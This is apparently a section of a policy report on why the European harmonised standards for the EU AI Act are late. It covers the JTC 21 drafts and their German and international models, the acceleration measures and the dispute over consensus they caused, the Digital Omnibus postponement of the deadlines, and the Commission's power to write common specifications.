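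DIN/TS 92004, the German risk scheme for AI systems, covers the same subject as prEN 18228. Similarities between them would be weak evidence of German influence, because both could draw on older safety standards. In 2024, Deussen's list of likely models for the European drafts included ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, but not the German document. The European draft takes the term "risk management file" from ISO 14971 and also cites international sources for its other terms on the risk management system.

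VDE SPEC 90012, which the engineering association VDE published in 2022, breaks trustworthiness down into values, criteria, indicators and observable facts, and expresses the result as a set of ratings, much like an energy label. The published drafts on risk and logging instead start from possible harms and set out what the provider has to do about them, and neither uses a rating label. The specification could have served as a model for the trustworthiness framework, but given these differences, its influence on the European texts can at best be presumed.

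Kuch of DAkkS warned that laboratories lacked both metrics for their test methods and good reference data. To compare two hiring tools, for instance, a laboratory would need an agreed measure of success and a set of applications with known right answers. Without these, two laboratories could test the same tool and reach opposite results.

Her warning was well founded, and others saw the shortage too. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* called for experts in these two subjects to join WG 3 or WG 4. The late start of Parts 4 and 5 also fits her warning, but no public record shows that it changed a draft or caused the split. Her documented drafting role was international. In 2024 she was project editor of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

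### Does "international first" work for the AI Act?

In 2024 Hallensleben said that JTC 21, much like DIN, prefers to adopt international standards where they suffice, modify them where they don't, and write European ones only when neither works. This saves scarce experts' time and helps companies that sell worldwide avoid conflicting rules. Seyerlein-Klug warned that a consensus within JTC 21 could clash with existing standards or even with the interests of European industry.

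The policy has worked best for logging. SC 42, the international AI committee, wrote ISO/IEC 24970, which according to DIN provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. The European logging draft refers to this standard and adds what the Act requires, such as logs that show whether a system still matches the version the provider put on the market. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, relies less on international standards, but it takes its definition of data poisoning from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security.

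It worked badly for quality and risk management, the two subjects on which the others depend most. The EU needed new documents for both, and the most useful international models came from the medical device sector rather than SC 42. This may help explain why medical device makers were so prominent in the discussions Deussen described.

This is awkward for the German committee, because its sub-groups are modelled on SC 42, a structure that suits the technical standards but not the documents that carry the legal requirements. Even for logging, where the work succeeded, the international standard belongs to the sub-group on foundations and conformity, while DIN assigns the European draft that builds on it to the trustworthiness sub-group. As with accuracy, a German company has to follow both sub-groups.

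## Why are the standards late, and what has been done about it?

The AI Act standards were first due in April 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, only the quality management standard, EN 18286, was finished by 21 October 2026. The table compares the dates that the Commission and the standards bodies announced with what happened. The April 2025 forecast comes from Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025), a Euronews article, and the September 2025 forecast from the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), slides that JTC 21's secretariat prepared for member-state officials.

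| Date of plan | Who planned | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission, first request | Delivery by April 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | JTC 21's chair | Drafts by about the end of 2024, publication by about the end of 2025 at the latest | First enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, first standard published in July 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN-CENELEC | Work probably complete in 2026 | One of ten subjects finished by October 2026 |
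| June 2025 | Commission, second request | Delivery by 31 August 2025, expiry of the request on 28 February 2027 | Delivery date missed |
| September 2025 | JTC 21's secretariat | First standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 | Met by EN 18286 |
| October 2025 | Technical boards of CEN and CENELEC | Key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026 | Only EN 18286 available when the quarter began |

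Nobody could have met the deadline in the European Commission's June 2025 request. The Commission adopted the request on 23 June, 69 days before the standards were due, and no draft had yet reached public enquiry. The enquiry alone gives countries 84 days to vote and comment, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The secretariat's slides give the deadline as August 2026, which would have been more realistic, but the Commission's decision and the Parliament's briefing both give 2025.

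The original deadline was also tight. It allowed 23 months, whereas European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EN 18286 was published three years and two months after the first request. JTC 21 therefore missed its deadlines by a wide margin, but it seems to have produced this one standard faster than is usual in Europe.

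Individual drafts have slipped as well. JTC 21 expected a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to enter enquiry on 23 January 2026 and one on accuracy and robustness on 11 February, according to the December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The logging part entered enquiry on 28 May, after JTC 21 split the document, and work on accuracy and robustness restarted as separate projects in August.

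The catalogue entries for two drafts list planned publication dates after the Commission's request expires. The date is 30 March 2027 for CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft and 30 May 2027 for its logging draft, *prEN 18229-1* (2026). These dates are only rough guides. The iTeh Standards entry for EN 18286 once listed 31 January 2027, but the standard appeared six months earlier.

### Stated causes

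DIN says in its annual report for 2025 that the AI Act work could not meet the Commission's deadline because there were still major difficulties in finding consensus. In late 2025, for example, WG 2 was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk management draft alone, according to ETUC.

JTC 21's secretariat also told the member states that consensus takes time, that the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The number of experts involved is consistent with this account. In July 2024, JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, counted 140 working directly in the committee, and CEN-CENELEC now cite more than 300.

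At JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, the Commission's representatives, by contrast, attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, the German convenor of the cybersecurity group, had complained in 2024 that too few experts were writing text. She also described her group as a mixture of people who knew cybersecurity and people who knew AI.

These explanations are compatible. A committee that doubles in size but gains few authors has more opinions to reconcile and produces hardly more text. An expert who is new to drafting may also need help from the few who already do most of the writing.

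Hallensleben had foreseen much of this. His slides for the 2024 DIN and DKE webinar list limited capacity, delays in international standards, diverging interests and the room for interpretation in the Act as risks to the timetable. To save time, he planned to skip the Commission's formal assessment of whether a draft can become a harmonised standard and have Commission officials judge the drafts directly. But by November 2025 the Commission had decided to formally assess every requested standard before the standard goes to enquiry.

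The Commission reviewed a working draft of the cybersecurity standard in late 2025 and found that it needed improvements before it could support a presumption of conformity. The drafters then rewrote it extensively. The enquiry opened on 15 May 2026, according to the Lithuanian catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026). The review delayed the draft, but a refusal after publication would probably have caused a longer delay.

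### Inferred causes

The poor fit between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act almost certainly added to the delay, since adopting an existing text would have been much quicker than writing new ones. Hallensleben did not say how much delay it caused.

The drafters also began before the law was final. The Act appeared in the Official Journal only in July 2024, nine months before the standards were originally due, so some early work probably needed revision.

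DIN connects its funding gap to the European cybersecurity and data protection committee that it manages, not to JTC 21, so the gap can be listed as a cause of the delay only with qualification. DIN also reports that it obtained more money after raising the problem in a German strategy forum, and that its office supported JTC 21's working groups on individual projects in 2025. At most, the gap is a sign that standards bodies are short of money for running committees.

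### The acceleration measures of autumn 2025

On 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee all their committees, postponed new JTC 21 projects with no direct link to the Commission's request. According to the November ETUC newsletter, these projects must wait until the responsible working group has dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

In mid-October the boards adopted two exceptional measures:

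- JTC 21 should set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts.
- If the vote at public enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC may publish a draft without a formal vote.

The secretariat had already shortened administrative steps and added staff or other resources. It had also asked the national standards bodies to support their new experts and to send only high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus.

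WG 2 had set aside earlier contributions on a catalogue of risks to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. Meanwhile, JTC 21's advisory group began a technical report on the structure and likely content of the missing standards, so that companies could start preparing before the standards were available.

### What a national committee could lose

Suppose the joint committee's data sub-group supports the draft standard on bias but thinks a test in it doesn't work for small datasets. Under the normal procedure, Germany can vote for the draft at the enquiry and attach a comment. The drafters then discuss the comment and revise the text, and Germany can still vote against the revised text at the formal vote.

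If CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, Germany can still comment, but the faulty test stays in the first edition. CEN-CENELEC promised that JTC 21 would address such comments in the next version and start preparing it immediately after publication. To stop the test sooner, Germany would have to vote against the whole draft and find enough allies. A committee that supports most of a standard would therefore have to choose between accepting the fault and delaying the whole standard.

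The small drafting group also reduces the influence of experts in the working groups. The working groups were to receive the six delayed drafts as finished texts, for information and final comments. A country without an author in the drafting group would therefore see the texts late.

The German timetable could make the loss of a formal vote worse. The European enquiry on EN 18286 closed on 22 January 2026, but DIN invited public comments on the German edition from 20 February to 20 April. Those comments could still inform Germany's decision at the formal vote in June. Without that vote, they would have come too late to affect the first edition.

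The risk management draft seems to follow the same pattern. It entered the European enquiry on 7 May 2026, so a twelve-week enquiry would have ended around 30 July. The German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft was open for comments from 11 September to 11 November. Members of the joint committee can comment earlier through their sub-group, so the timing mostly affects people outside the committee.

CEN and CENELEC have been more cautious than the October decision requires. For example, they did not skip the formal vote on EN 18286. The calendar that JTC 21 presented in November 2025 also kept meetings for resolving comments, although with strict time limits. CEN and CENELEC could still skip the formal vote on later drafts.

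### The dispute over consensus

Several members of JTC 21 objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). CMS reports that the accelerated drafts dealt mainly with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Technical choices on these subjects can decide who suffers discrimination, so it matters who makes them.

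CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the Commission's side and the European organisations that represent groups such as consumers and employees. The drafting group would only prepare texts, the working groups could still comment on them, and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. JTC 21's chair also drew up a plan to carry out the measures while taking the experts' concerns into account.

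The reply addresses the worry about secrecy better than the worry about consensus. An open enquiry lets people object, but consensus also requires somebody to try to settle the objections before publication, and the shortcut postpones that work to the next edition. The best defence of the measures is that they give companies a standard to use sooner, and a second edition can correct its flaws. This defence depends on the second edition arriving quickly, which JTC 21's record gives little reason to expect.

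The foreword to DIN's annual report neither supports nor opposes the measures. In 2024 Hallensleben had called for leaner CEN-CENELEC procedures so that there would be more time to agree on content, but he was speaking as chair of the European committee, not for Germany.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

The EU also postponed the legal duties themselves. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to link their start to the availability of standards and other support. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead:

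| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are not ready. Fixed dates are harder on companies than the Commission's proposal, but they let companies plan. Linking the dates to the standards might also have rewarded companies in the drafting committees for working slowly.

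In the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for a law, the Parliament and the Council blame late standards for making compliance more burdensome than expected. They also blame the member states' delays in setting up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. A further recital mentions missing common specifications and guidance, which are largely the Commission's responsibility.

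The Omnibus changes the date for machinery, and most of the AI Act's duties will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for those requirements exist, machine builders may rely on the AI Act standards that cover them. German machine builders therefore still have a reason to follow JTC 21's work.

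### Did the postponement only buy time?

The practical case for postponement is strong. Hallensleben's 2024 plan gave companies about half a year between the publication of the standards and the start of the duties. Under the original dates, the provider of a hiring tool would have had EN 18286 for only a few weeks before the duties began, and no harmonised standard for anything else. It could have complied by its own methods, but might have had to redo much of the work when the standards appeared.

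Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Better-timed standards would not address her underlying objection that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems.

Her criticism is largely right about the core of the Act, since the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 are much the same. But moving machinery to a different law is more than "cosmetic". The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component and extends a simplified form of quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

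The delay leaves the people whom the Act protects with less protection, and this effect can last beyond December 2027. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The delay therefore gives providers sixteen more months to put systems on the market under this exemption.

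In November 2025, CMS advised companies to work on things they would need under any version of the standards, such as data governance, risk management, documentation and bias testing. That advice still makes sense for the subjects without a finished standard.

### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not fit the request or do too little for fundamental rights. It can do so only if no harmonised standard for the requirements in question has been cited and none is expected within a reasonable period.

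A provider that follows a common specification gets a presumption of conformity, as with a harmonised standard. Otherwise, it must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements, it has to repeal the common specification, so companies might have to adapt twice.

The missed deadline of August 2025 satisfies one of the conditions for a common specification. Whether a standard will arrive within a reasonable period is a matter of judgement and may differ by subject. Risk management and cybersecurity have reached the enquiry stage, which makes a common specification hard to justify for now. The case for one is stronger for accuracy and robustness, whose current projects began only in August 2026. However, the Commission would face the same lack of experts and tested methods as JTC 21.

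The joint committee would lose influence with common specifications, because representatives of the member states' governments vote on them and DIN and DKE have no vote. In 2024, Hallensleben suggested that one way to resolve difficulties in reaching consensus was to make clear to everyone how unwelcome the effects of common specifications would be.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed to clarify when it may use them, as part of its planned reform of European standardisation. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission also wants to set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and to let companies use interim results to support conformity. The last change, if it becomes law, could help providers waiting for standards that are stuck between enquiry and publication.
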